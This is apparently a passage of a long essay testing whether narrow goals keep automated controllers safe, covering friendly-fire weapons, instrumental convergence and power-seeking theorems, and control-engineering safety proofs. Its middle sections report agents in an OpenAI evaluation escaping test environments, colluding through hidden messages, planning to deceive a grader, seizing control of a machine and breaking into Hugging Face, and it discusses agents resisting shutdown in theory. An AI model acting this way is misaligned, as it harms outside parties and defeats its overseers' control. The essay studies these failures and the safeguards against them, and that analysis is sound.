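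This record looks worse as a share of engagements than as a share of flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. Patriot also engaged nine enemy missiles, at least eight of them successfully. Hawley notes that two of its 11 engagements (18%) were therefore against friendly aircraft.

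Both figures are correct, and they are compatible. The Board estimated that Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they made four million observations and misclassified one in two million, the system would make two mistakes. That error rate is very low, but with only nine real targets, almost a fifth of the system's shots would still be at friendly aircraft.

People also choose the wrong targets when they have more control. The Board mentions an American aircraft that fired on a Patriot battery during the same war, mistaking it for an enemy battery. The cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American jets over the Red Sea, hitting one and missing the other. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* dates the incident to 22 December 2024. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators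 concluded the captain had a poor grasp of the situation and his team could not help him regain it. In March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in what Central Command, quoted in NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives*, called an apparent friendly fire incident. All six crew members survived. SlashGear's *This American Fighter Jet Has Never Lost An In-Air Battle* cites early reports that the pilot of a single Kuwaiti fighter shot down all three.

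### What the repairs changed

One way torpedo designers protect the firing ship is with an arming device, which keeps the warhead from exploding until the torpedo has run a set distance. This helps less against a circling torpedo, because the device measures how far the torpedo has travelled, not how far it is from the submarine. An electric torpedo of Tang's day ran at about 15 metres per second, so in 20 seconds it would have covered some 300 metres. A warhead set to arm after 200 metres would have been armed when the torpedo came back.

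An anti-circling device stops a torpedo or disables its warhead if the torpedo turns too far from its original course. But a homing torpedo needs to turn, so a strict limit would let some enemy ships escape.

Designers can also have a homing torpedo's microphones switch on later, while still having it steer toward the loudest propellers. Suppose a submarine fires at a ship 2,000 metres away and the microphones switch on after 400 metres. The ship is then 1,600 metres ahead of the torpedo and the submarine 400 metres behind. If sound weakens with the square of distance, the submarine will seem as loud as the ship even if its propellers make only a sixteenth of the noise, since (1,600 / 400)² = 16. If the microphones switch on halfway to the ship, the submarine would have to make as much noise as the ship to seem as loud.

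Most of the repairs proposed after the Patriot accidents would restrict when the weapon acts or give people better information. British commanders recommended testing every aircraft's IFF after take-off and warning its crew whenever it failed. The Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft, a reliable IFF and more control for Patriot's operators. The tighter criteria that the British board favoured come closest to altering a goal, because they change what counts as a target, but the interceptor would still pursue any target it was given in the same way.

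### Whether the goal did the harm

These cases count against the premise that no controller has worked against its users to reach its setpoint. If McLachlan is right about U-862, the submarine's torpedo was reducing its steering error by heading for the crew that had fired it. Someone who thinks goals are dangerous could add that homing made the mistake far worse, because a homing torpedo can turn and follow a submarine that tries to get away, while an ordinary torpedo that misses usually keeps going. Any clean record these weapons have is also partly due to engineering, since designers had to add arming distances and turning limits to protect the crews.

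A defender of the argument from controllers can reply that Tang's torpedo had no target-seeking goal and still killed 78 people. Unguided shells and bombs also hit friendly troops, so a goal is not necessary for this kind of accident. The defender's best evidence, though, is U-862's escape. Once the submarine went quiet, the torpedo chasing it had nothing to follow. The torpedo could not infer that the submarine was still nearby and wait for it to surface, as a human hunter might have done.

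The torpedo also treated its crew as a target rather than an obstacle. No weapon described here attacked its operators to prevent them from recalling it, just as MCAS did nothing to prevent pilots from switching it off. The premise therefore holds if it is narrowed to say that no controller is known to have acted against people because they were keeping it from reaching its setpoint.

The narrower wording leaves out a kind of harm that can be very large. Gizmodo quotes Scharre's warning about "mass fratricide", in which many autonomous weapons of one type share a fault and attack their own side at once. The weapons would need no general competence and no goal broader than hitting the next target. So the unqualified claim that goals are harmless is false for weapons. A narrow goal is harmless only if a mistake about its object does little damage, which is true of a thermostat but not of a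 missile.

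## Whether a narrow goal stays harmless in a generally capable system

Guided weapons can do great harm with a narrow goal, but they are little evidence of how a generally capable machine would behave with one. The argument from controllers depends on that case, which is unknown. If a capable enough system would seek access and resources whatever its goal, narrowing its goal would not make it safe and would matter much less than the argument implies.

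The reason to expect this is the instrumental convergence thesis. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its usual wording in 2012. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes Bostrom's version, which says that some things, such as money or continued operation, would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom infers that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

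Bostrom's famous paper clip example can start from a modest goal. In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, Salib and Goldstein (2025) retell a version in which an AI system has to make exactly one million paper clips. After making them, it can never be completely certain of its count, so it keeps checking and eventually turns the solar system into equipment for counting paper clips. If the system is 99.9% sure after the first count and each recount halves the remaining doubt, the chance of an error after ten recounts is about one in a million. That chance never reaches zero, so another recount always reduces the doubt a little further. A thermostat avoids this because its designers gave it a tolerance, so it stops acting once the reading is within a narrow band. A paper clip system that only had to be 99.9% sure would also have stopped after the first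 count.

### A fork with four ends

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized the thesis mathematically in 2021, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Their model is a world with a finite number of states, each with a reward. The agent repeatedly chooses which state to go to next, and later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

In a simple example, an agent at a fork can go left to a single end state, A, or right to a room from which it can reach B, C or D. The agent stays forever in whichever end state it reaches, both routes take equally long, and only the end states carry rewards. If someone draws the four rewards independently at random, each end state is equally likely to have the highest, so the right path is better three times in four.

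Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward for being in s now, V(s) is the total that the best policy would collect from s onward, and γ is a number below 1 by which each step of delay shrinks a reward. The average runs over the rewards that the agent might have. An end state with reward r pays r at every later step, which is worth γr/(1 − γ) in total. The factor in front reduces this to r, so power here is the average of the best reward still within reach. If each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, that average is 0.5 on the left path and 0.75 on the right.

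The theorem also holds without random rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 3, 0, 1 and 2, can be assigned to the end states in 24 orders. A gets the highest reward in 6 of these, and the right path is better in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for two paths that each lead to places the agent could not otherwise reach. If the options on one path include a copy of the options on the other, at least as many reorderings of the rewards favour the path with more options as favour the other.

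Such models usually treat being switched off as a state the agent can't leave, like A. If there were 99 other end states, staying on would be the better choice for 99% of random rewards. Turner and colleagues infer that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that the best policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

A thermostat keeps the same options whichever action it takes. At 19 °C it can turn the furnace on or off, and a minute later it has the same two choices and can still bring the room to any temperature it could have reached before. Somebody may unplug it, but nothing it does makes that more or less likely.

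A capable system with the same setpoint might have such a choice, and it would not need to value options for their own sake. Suppose that on any given day there is one chance in 1,000 that someone will switch it off for good, and that it could disable the switch. If its goal is to keep the room at 20 °C for the next hour, the switch threatens that goal with a probability of about 1 in 24,000, and tampering is hardly worth the trouble. If its goal is to keep the room at 20 °C for ten years, the probability of being switched off is

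1 − 0.999³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 97%

A goal that is narrow in every respect except its time horizon can still give a capable system a strong reason to interfere with the people around it.

### Gallow's and Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that Bostrom's wording conflates two claims, that power may help with many goals and that many agents will pursue it. The second doesn't follow from the first, because agents usually care about more than one thing. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The argument that AI will take over needs an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

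He also thinks that Turner's theorem gives little support to that claim. Avoiding shutdown is different from seizing resources, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture the step from one to the other. Their count of end states is also easy to manipulate. Suppose engineers replace end state A with nine harmless ones, where the agent counts sheep in slightly different ways. The best of the twelve end states is now on the left path nine times in twelve, so under most rewards the agent does best by going left and counting sheep. Thorstad's own example is a large network of such states, which he calls Dreamland. A defender of the theorem could accept this result, but then engineers could remove the danger by offering agents a Dreamland. The more natural response is that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, but then we can no longer infer much about what an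 agent will do from the number of end states.

Thorstad's third objection concerns the reorderings. An agent that gives A a reward of 3 always goes left, even though 18 of the 24 orders would have sent it right. That count matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other orders. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but he does not think he avoided it by mere luck.

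Salib and Goldstein report that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow concludes that the thesis contains "grains of truth" but does not make catastrophe the default. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that very intelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but that disempowering people could close options, since it might leave fewer agents to deal with. Gallow also argues that showing AI to be power-seeking in a worrying sense requires substantial assumptions about its goals.

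The best reply to the point about reorderings is that training does not pick goals at random. Developers reward systems for finishing tasks. If extra access helps with many kinds of task, training can teach a system to seek it without anyone intending that. Instrumental convergence then becomes a testable claim about what training rewards. Another reply is that Thorstad's target is the argument for human disempowerment, and a system with a narrow goal can do far less harm than that and still break into other people's computers.

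Thorstad also relies on language models' moral understanding. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. Salib and Goldstein argued similarly in May 2025 that language models "do not appear to be maximizers of any kind", because they learned to reason mostly by imitating people. But they warned that newer models also train on problems with automatically checkable answers, which rewards results however the model gets them, and that this might bring the strange behaviour back.

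### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string. The goal is narrow because it concerns one program and is met once the agent submits the right string. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it let some agents work for days. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

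Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI stated in its August 2026 technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents given such tasks often began to probe their surroundings, and some found a way to leave messages for one another. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

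Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers the period from 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

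Early accounts described the agents as looking for answers. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation that they had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scorer, the program that would grade them. It analysed 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, using the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. The reasoning mentioned information about the scorer or access to it in 97 cases, solutions or records of other attempts in 89, and a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials in 66. About 60 of the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 to find solutions or records.

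These numbers are rough. METR had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classify the reasoning and did not inspect the results in detail. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis, but could not rule it out.

Whichever account of the motive is right, the agents treated access to another company's computers as a means to passing a test. When the room's heater was too weak for a cold night, the thermostat just kept it running at full power. The agents also couldn't reach their goal with the means they had, but they looked for others. A narrow goal stays harmless as long as the system can meet it in the permitted way or, like a thermostat, has no other way to try.

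Some of the agents' behavior fits the thesis poorly. If continued operation helps with almost any goal, an agent should be reluctant to give it up. Yet some agents risked failing their own tasks, or agreed to end their runs early, to get information for the others. One of these agents still had a very large budget for further work. They did this partly because many believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. But METR also found that agents often expressed a wish to help "peers" or "the collective". These agents may have started with a narrow goal and taken on a broader one, so the incident is an imperfect test of narrow goals.

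The incident is a better test of Thorstad's appeal to moral understanding. METR found that agents often recognised that breaking into Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but such doubts rarely stopped them. A model's answer to a question about tumours is therefore weak evidence of how it will act during a long task. Still, one agent refused to take part, and another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, though it continued to use its stolen access. These two cases give some support to Thorstad's distinction between pursuing power and pursuing it at any cost.

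In a smaller case from OpenAI's report, an agent had a goal almost as narrow as a thermostat's. During training, it had to publish a post on a practice social media site so that the post's "updated" time read exactly noon on 22 April 2025. It did not need to keep the time at that value for years, and OpenAI mentions no other agents in this case. The site gave the agent no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, discovered that it could take full control of the machine, did so and changed the time. This gave it far more access than anyone had meant it to have.

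### Ineffective and dangerous

Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that agents trained to pursue a single objective would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous". The Hugging Face agents were very ineffective in one way. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, they had found a shortcut that would have earned them a passing score. They did not use it at once because they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had cheated. According to METR, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents spent days trying to deceive an examiner that did not exist. They also seem to have learned nothing useful about the scorer from the break-in.

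The agents were also dangerous, partly because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them. A better informed agent would have submitted its answer and stopped. A system can be bad at achieving its final goal but very good at the steps it takes toward it, so, contrary to the prediction, it can fail at the goal and still do harm. These agents were skilled enough at attacking computers to get into a well-defended company.

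Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that they had a different case in mind. Each agent had a single objective during the test, but OpenAI had trained the models on many kinds of task, including work with other agents. The prediction may still hold for a system trained on only one objective, since such a system would probably lack the general skills that made these agents dangerous. But companies are building agents with general skills and then giving them particular jobs, and the prediction is less reassuring about those agents than it seems.

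### Weak containment and persistent models

One could explain the incident with little reference to goals, by saying that the agents got out because OpenAI had contained them badly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity that staff traced to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

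Better containment might well have prevented the harm, but weak containment does not explain why the agents tried to get out.

Training explains more of the behaviour. A research prototype that METR's report calls the "highly-persistent internal model" drove most of the attack, and about 95% of the agents involved were instances of it. OpenAI found from training records that the model had sometimes earned rewards for exploiting faults in its surroundings, as with the agent that changed the time on the post. Such probing became more frequent over one of the model's training runs. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the exchange of messages the longer it let them reason. It therefore blames an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

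This explanation is compatible with instrumental convergence and supports the reply to Thorstad about random goals. Nobody at OpenAI had decided to teach a model to seek access. Training rewarded finished tasks, and because access sometimes helped to finish them, it also reinforced the habit of seeking access. But the explanation does affect what to expect from other systems. If the agents worked out for themselves that access would help, any sufficiently competent model might do the same, but if they were repeating a habit that faulty training tasks had rewarded, a model trained on better tasks might report that its task was impossible.

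OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise computers outside its task during ExploitGym, first with the light instructions it uses for research models and then with the instructions and software of its coding product, which encourage the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary results, the rate could drop to less than 1% of its earlier level. The goal was the same in both cases, so a narrow goal and high competence do not always lead to break-ins. However, OpenAI was testing its own product and has an interest in this result, and the remaining break-ins can still matter. If 10% of agents had misbehaved before, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 1,000 misbehaving in every million runs.

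People also use capable AI agents every day for ordinary work, such as writing software, and nearly all of it ends without a similar incident. Anyone who holds that competence alone turns every small goal into a search for power has to explain why. The reason may be that most ordinary tasks are possible and fairly short, so seeking extra access would waste effort. If so, the record is reassuring for users but provides little evidence about the conditions that produced the break-in.

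As with the Patriot missile, the rate depends greatly on the denominator. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Even if there were only 20,000, the 1,200 that exchanged messages were 6% of the total. But if those 20,000 were spread evenly over the tasks, only about 4,400 had tasks that no model had ever solved. If nearly all of the 1,200 came from that group, about a quarter of the group exchanged messages. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents, in which agents escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies. Nobody can calculate a rate from those incidents without knowing how many runs they came from.

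### Varying breadth and competence separately

None of this evidence compares narrow goals with broad ones. In the Hugging Face incident, the assigned goals were all narrow and the models all highly capable, so it can't show whether broader goals would have made things worse or whether weaker models would have behaved differently. To test the two factors separately, researchers could give a weaker and a stronger model the same simulated office network, sealed off from the real world, in which some systems are within reach but out of bounds. Each model would have a narrow goal in half its runs, such as setting one value once, and a broad goal in the rest, such as maximizing a company's sales over many simulated years. The researchers would then count the runs in which the model broke into a forbidden system.

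With made-up percentages, the two main hypotheses predict these results:

| Goal | Model | Break-ins if a broad goal is also needed | Break-ins if competence is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Weaker | 1% | 1% |
| Narrow | Stronger | 1% | 3% |
| Broad | Weaker | 1% | 1% |
| Broad | Stronger | 3% | 3% |

The hypotheses differ only in the second row, so the result there distinguishes between them. The researchers would need roughly 1,200 runs per row, or 4,800 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the pattern in the third column with the usual statistical test. OpenAI launched far more runs than that in July.

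The runs would have to be independent. Many of the 700 agents in the attack joined because others had already found a way in, so statistically they are closer to one event than to 700. Every model should also have the same amount of time, because OpenAI's results suggest that longer runs alone make trouble more likely. Each goal should have a possible and an impossible version. If the stronger model broke in only when a narrow goal was impossible, narrow goals would be a real but conditional safeguard, and developers could improve it by teaching models to give up.

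Training is the hardest factor to hold constant. A stronger model has usually had more training with rewards, and so more chances to learn that breaking rules is rewarded. Researchers would need two models of equal ability, only one of which had trained on faulty tasks. Outsiders can hardly produce such a pair, and they do not have access to the model most worth studying, which METR could not run during the investigation and OpenAI had shut down by 25 July.

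## Whether the safety methods of control engineering carry over to learned systems

Control engineers can often prove that a controller is stable before anyone switches it on. Nobody can do this for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and whether anyone ever could depends on the assumptions such a proof requires.

### What a safety proof needs

The heated room provides a small example. The outside air is at 0 °C and the windows are shut. The room loses 200 watts per degree, the heater supplies 1,800 watts per degree of error, and warming the room by one degree takes 2 million joules. If D is the difference between the room's temperature and the 18 °C at which it settles, then

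dD/dt = −(1,800 + 200) / 2,000,000 × D = −0.001 × D

with time in seconds. Any difference shrinks to 37% of its size in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, so the temperature cannot run away.

The proof needs a model of the plant (here, two numbers), a setpoint that someone wrote down, and an actuator with known limits. The heater is at its full 8 kilowatts below about 15.6 °C and off above 20 °C, so the equation holds only between those temperatures. The proof also needs an operating envelope, since an open window changes the numbers in the model. Proofs for aircraft need the same things in more detail. The X-29 models that Grauer used cover the pilot's stick, the control laws, the actuators, the airframe, the sensors, the filters and the time delays.

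A neural network trained to run this heater would be hard to analyse, but the room, the heater's limits and the target temperature would stay the same. A general AI agent with a computer is much further from meeting the conditions. Its plant is whatever it can reach, including other people and their machines, and nobody has equations for those. Its operator gives it an instruction, but Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that the instruction may not capture what the operator meant, and that training may give the system a different goal anyway. Engineers can limit how much text the agent sends, but not what the text leads others to do. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations itself, so conditions in use will drift away from the envelope covered by testing.

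### The X-15

Adaptive controllers, which retune themselves while they run, are the closest thing in control engineering to a system that learns. Engineers developed them in the 1950s for aircraft whose flight conditions vary too much for any single fixed gain. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) reports that an early method called the MIT rule changed each setting in whichever direction reduced the error. It could become unstable if the adjustment lagged too far behind the measurement.

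The American X-15 rocket plane flew to the edge of space, where control surfaces have almost no air to push against. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the controller monitored its own output for slow swings, about one every two seconds, that signal instability. It lowered the gain when it detected them and raised it otherwise. This deliberately kept the aircraft close to instability, whereas the usual gain margin would allow the gain to double before the aircraft became unstable. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two aircraft.

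On 15 November 1967, a minute after Major Michael Adams launched from a bomber, a motor in an experiment on the wingtip began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct what followed in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. The aircraft drifted to the side while ground control assured Adams that he was on course. It then went into a spin and came out in a steep inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. After 17 seconds of this the aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

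Barshi and colleagues attribute the breakup to loads from these oscillations, which the MH-96 was known to produce near maximum gain. Adams was supposed to disengage the system when he switched to manual control, and they think doing so would probably have prevented the oscillations. But they trace the accident to the untested experiment, and think ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it when the malfunctions appeared.

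Dydek and colleagues are more confident that better control theory would have been enough. They simulated the flight with a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft was lost with the MH-96 but completed the flight with a modern adaptive controller. They conclude that such a controller would have made all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safe. That conclusion goes well beyond what they showed, because they chose the fault they simulated, and no control law could have corrected what ground control was telling Adams.

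The crash also doesn't prove that adaptation is dangerous. The X-15-3 made 65 of the programme's 199 flights, so even if the three aircraft had been equally safe, there was about a one in three chance that the only fatal crash would involve that aircraft. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. How reassuring that is depends on how much crewed vehicles have used such systems.

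### A correct proof about the wrong plant

In the 1960s and 1970s, control theorists replaced rules of thumb with proofs. They looked for a quantity, like energy, that combines the tracking error with the error in the controller's settings, and showed that it can never increase. In 1982, Charles Rohrs, Gunter Stein and colleagues showed that controllers with such proofs could still become unstable if the model left out small, fast dynamics in the plant.

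In their best-known example, the model describes a plant that responds to commands with a lag of one second. The real plant has two further lags, each of roughly a fifteenth of a second. With feedback of strength k, the poles of the real system are the solutions of

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0

and the system is stable only if 31 × 259 is greater than 229 + 458k, which means that k must stay below about 17. The plant in the model is stable at any k.

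One of the simplest adaptive laws raises k at a rate equal to the square of the error. In the model this is harmless, because the error dies away and k stops rising. But if noise keeps the squared error at 0.01 on average, k rises by 0.01 per second and passes 17 after about 28 minutes. The controller may work perfectly until then, so a 20-minute test could miss the problem.

Engineers have found several ways to fix this. They can set the controller to ignore errors small enough to be noise, or vary the commands enough for it to learn the right settings. They can also keep the settings within fixed bounds, a method called projection. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) applies projection to Rohrs's example and proves that the system stays bounded for a stated class of neglected dynamics. A cap of 10 on k would be enough in the example above, but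 the designer has to know roughly how fast the neglected parts are to choose it.

An adaptive controller can have a problem similar to integral windup when its actuator reaches its limit. The error persists because the actuator can do no more, and the adaptive law responds by changing settings that did not cause the error. Dydek and colleagues calculate how much of the error comes from the limit and let their controller adapt only to the rest. This requires knowing the limit, so the fix depends on another condition of the classical proof.

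Adaptive control now works well within such restrictions. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes flight tests in which an added feedback loop made an aircraft unstable while the controller was still using a model of a stable aircraft. The controller quickly detected the instability and changed its gain. Designers also often add adaptation to a fixed controller, so that the learned part only corrects a design engineers already understand. Lavretsky and Wise do this for the X-29 in *Bode’s Integral Theorem and Flight Control*.

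These successes carry over only partly to AI. Annaswamy and Fradkov list what the standard proofs assume about the plant, including how many variables its equations need and whether a positive command pushes the output up or down. They say that stability is difficult to prove for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, and that the few existing attempts rely on additional assumptions. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) compares neglected dynamics to data that a system was not trained on. It notes that the guarantees no longer hold from every starting point once designers allow for such dynamics.

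### A simple controller in reserve

An overworked pilot had to remember to disengage the MH-96. Engineers can instead automate the switch to a backup. In a design that the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, an advanced controller runs the plant while a monitor tracks the plant's state. If the plant gets too close to the edge of a region known to be safe, the monitor switches control to a simple backup that engineers have verified. This allows the advanced controller to be a neural network that nobody fully understands.

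The hard part is deciding when to switch. In the earlier example of the unstable aircraft, a deviation of x degrees grows by 6x degrees per second and the controls can push it back by at most 30 degrees per second, so the aircraft cannot recover beyond 5 degrees. Suppose the switch takes 0.05 seconds, during which the learned controller may push as hard as it can in the wrong direction. A deviation of 2.4 degrees would then grow to 5, so the monitor has to act before the deviation reaches 2.4 degrees, which is less than half the recoverable range.

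The calculation requires a sensor that measures the deviation, a limit on the harm the learned controller can do before the switch, a backup that can recover from that point, and a definition of the safe state. It does not require information about how the learned controller works. Switching off an aircraft's controls in flight would not make it safe, so its designers must specify which angles and speeds are safe and show that the backup can hold them.

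Aviation regulators have so far concentrated on systems that stop learning before they enter service. In its 2024 roadmap for AI, the US Federal Aviation Administration treats these separately from systems that keep learning in flight. The European regulator, in guidance from the same year, assumes that training is finished at approval, and asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data cover them. An inspector can then test the same system that passengers will fly with. An AI agent that keeps notes from earlier tasks, or takes instructions from web pages, may behave differently from the one that was tested even if its trained network never changes.

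### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to extend the classical kind of proof to AI in general. Their plan has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model or, failing that, an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

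Their main reason is that tests cannot give enough confidence. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. A million safe miles by a self-driving car may stop being good evidence if other drivers start driving more aggressively around it. A system that recognises a test can behave well during the test and badly afterwards. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the collapse rate below 0.4% per decade.

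The comparison with a bridge is a little generous, because a learned system, unlike a bridge, might look for weaknesses in its inspection. Formal specifications are also much easier to write for some aims than for others. It is simple to state mathematically that a room never exceeds 28 °C, but specifying that a system never harms anyone requires definitions of harm and causation, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither is easy to formalise.

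Rohrs's example suggests a more serious objection. The proofs for his controllers were valid, but the controllers failed because the model left out two short lags. A world model for a general agent would leave out far more. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of a disaster is below one in a billion if the model is right. If there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the total risk could still be as high as about 1%, and a stricter proof would hardly lower it. Anthropic considers it "probably infeasible to mathematically guarantee the real-world safety of an AI system".

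Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this. They would use several world models, or models built to overestimate what could go wrong, much as projection keeps a controller's settings well away from dangerous values. This could work for an AI system that runs a power grid or a chemical plant, where engineers already have good models. For a general assistant, a model conservative enough to cover every possible effect of a message might rule out sending any. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the proposal, has since moved towards using estimates instead of proofs in his work on Scientist AI.

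### Safety cases for training

A safety case requires less than a proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a report that argues step by step, from evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use such reports. Calculations, test results and working procedures can count as evidence, so a developer can make a case without a complete model of the plant.

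OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company hopes this documentation will eventually amount to full safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that these can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors because, it says, each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

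The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes proposed safeguards under which developers would remove training tasks that reward cheating, attack their own containment to find gaps, and store records of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them. They would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop if the rate exceeds a set level. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would each have a veto over a run, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

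The automatic pause is a simple backup controller, but it might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. When a monitor flagged suspicious activity that June, OpenAI staff responded but advised that there was no need to stop. They had to judge what the activity meant, whereas a monitor on an aircraft can compare an angle with 2.4 degrees.

A training run has a fairly clear safe state, because developers can stop it without harming anybody. OpenAI says it can now halt the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop, which is slow compared with an aircraft's backup. In that time, 700 agents each issuing one command a second would issue 24,500 commands, and halting the agents would not undo what those commands did. The safe state is harder to define after release, when an agent may be halfway through moving a company's files or money. OpenAI's September guidelines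 do not cover that stage.

Training raises a further difficulty for safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A case made before a training run continues has to cover a model that does not yet exist. It therefore resembles a proof for an adaptive controller more than the approval of a finished aircraft, and like such a proof it can fail if training produces something the argument left out.

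OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, and that frontier training now takes place without live internet access. OpenAI has since proposed that every company should demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models cross an agreed threshold of capability. Such a threshold would work like the edge of an operating envelope, but OpenAI's preferred measure of capability is poor. It tracks how well a model predicts text, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that this misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could cross the threshold without its score changing.

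### Scoping general systems

Optimists can reply that nobody has to prove anything about a general model, because operators can restrict it when they deploy it. Suppose a shop uses a capable model to answer customers, and the shop's own software lets it only look up orders and issue up to 200 refunds a day of at most £50 each. However badly the model behaves, and whatever its goals, it cannot refund more than £10,000 a day. This is the same kind of limit as the 40 °C in the room with the stuck sensor. The limit does not cover what the model might persuade customers to do, but for many jobs that risk is modest.

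The usual answer is that buyers will not keep such restrictions. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi expects companies to face "dramatic competitive pressures" to compromise on them, as users turn tools into agents and remove people who no longer contribute. The shop's model would be more useful if it could also contact the courier, change the delivery address and negotiate with suppliers. Each permission is reasonable by itself, but together they make the worst case impossible to calculate.

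OpenAI's practice lends this some support. Once a model passes from research to internal use, employees can give it access to the wider internet, their messaging system, code and internal infrastructure. They want this broad access even though few buyers know the risks better than they do. OpenAI says it relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring at that stage.

But buyers do not want systems that take access nobody gave them. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, relates from press reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model went ahead without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the model would not have been good for users. Commercial pressure therefore seems to favour systems that have wide permissions and stay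 within them, which are harder to build than systems with narrow permissions.

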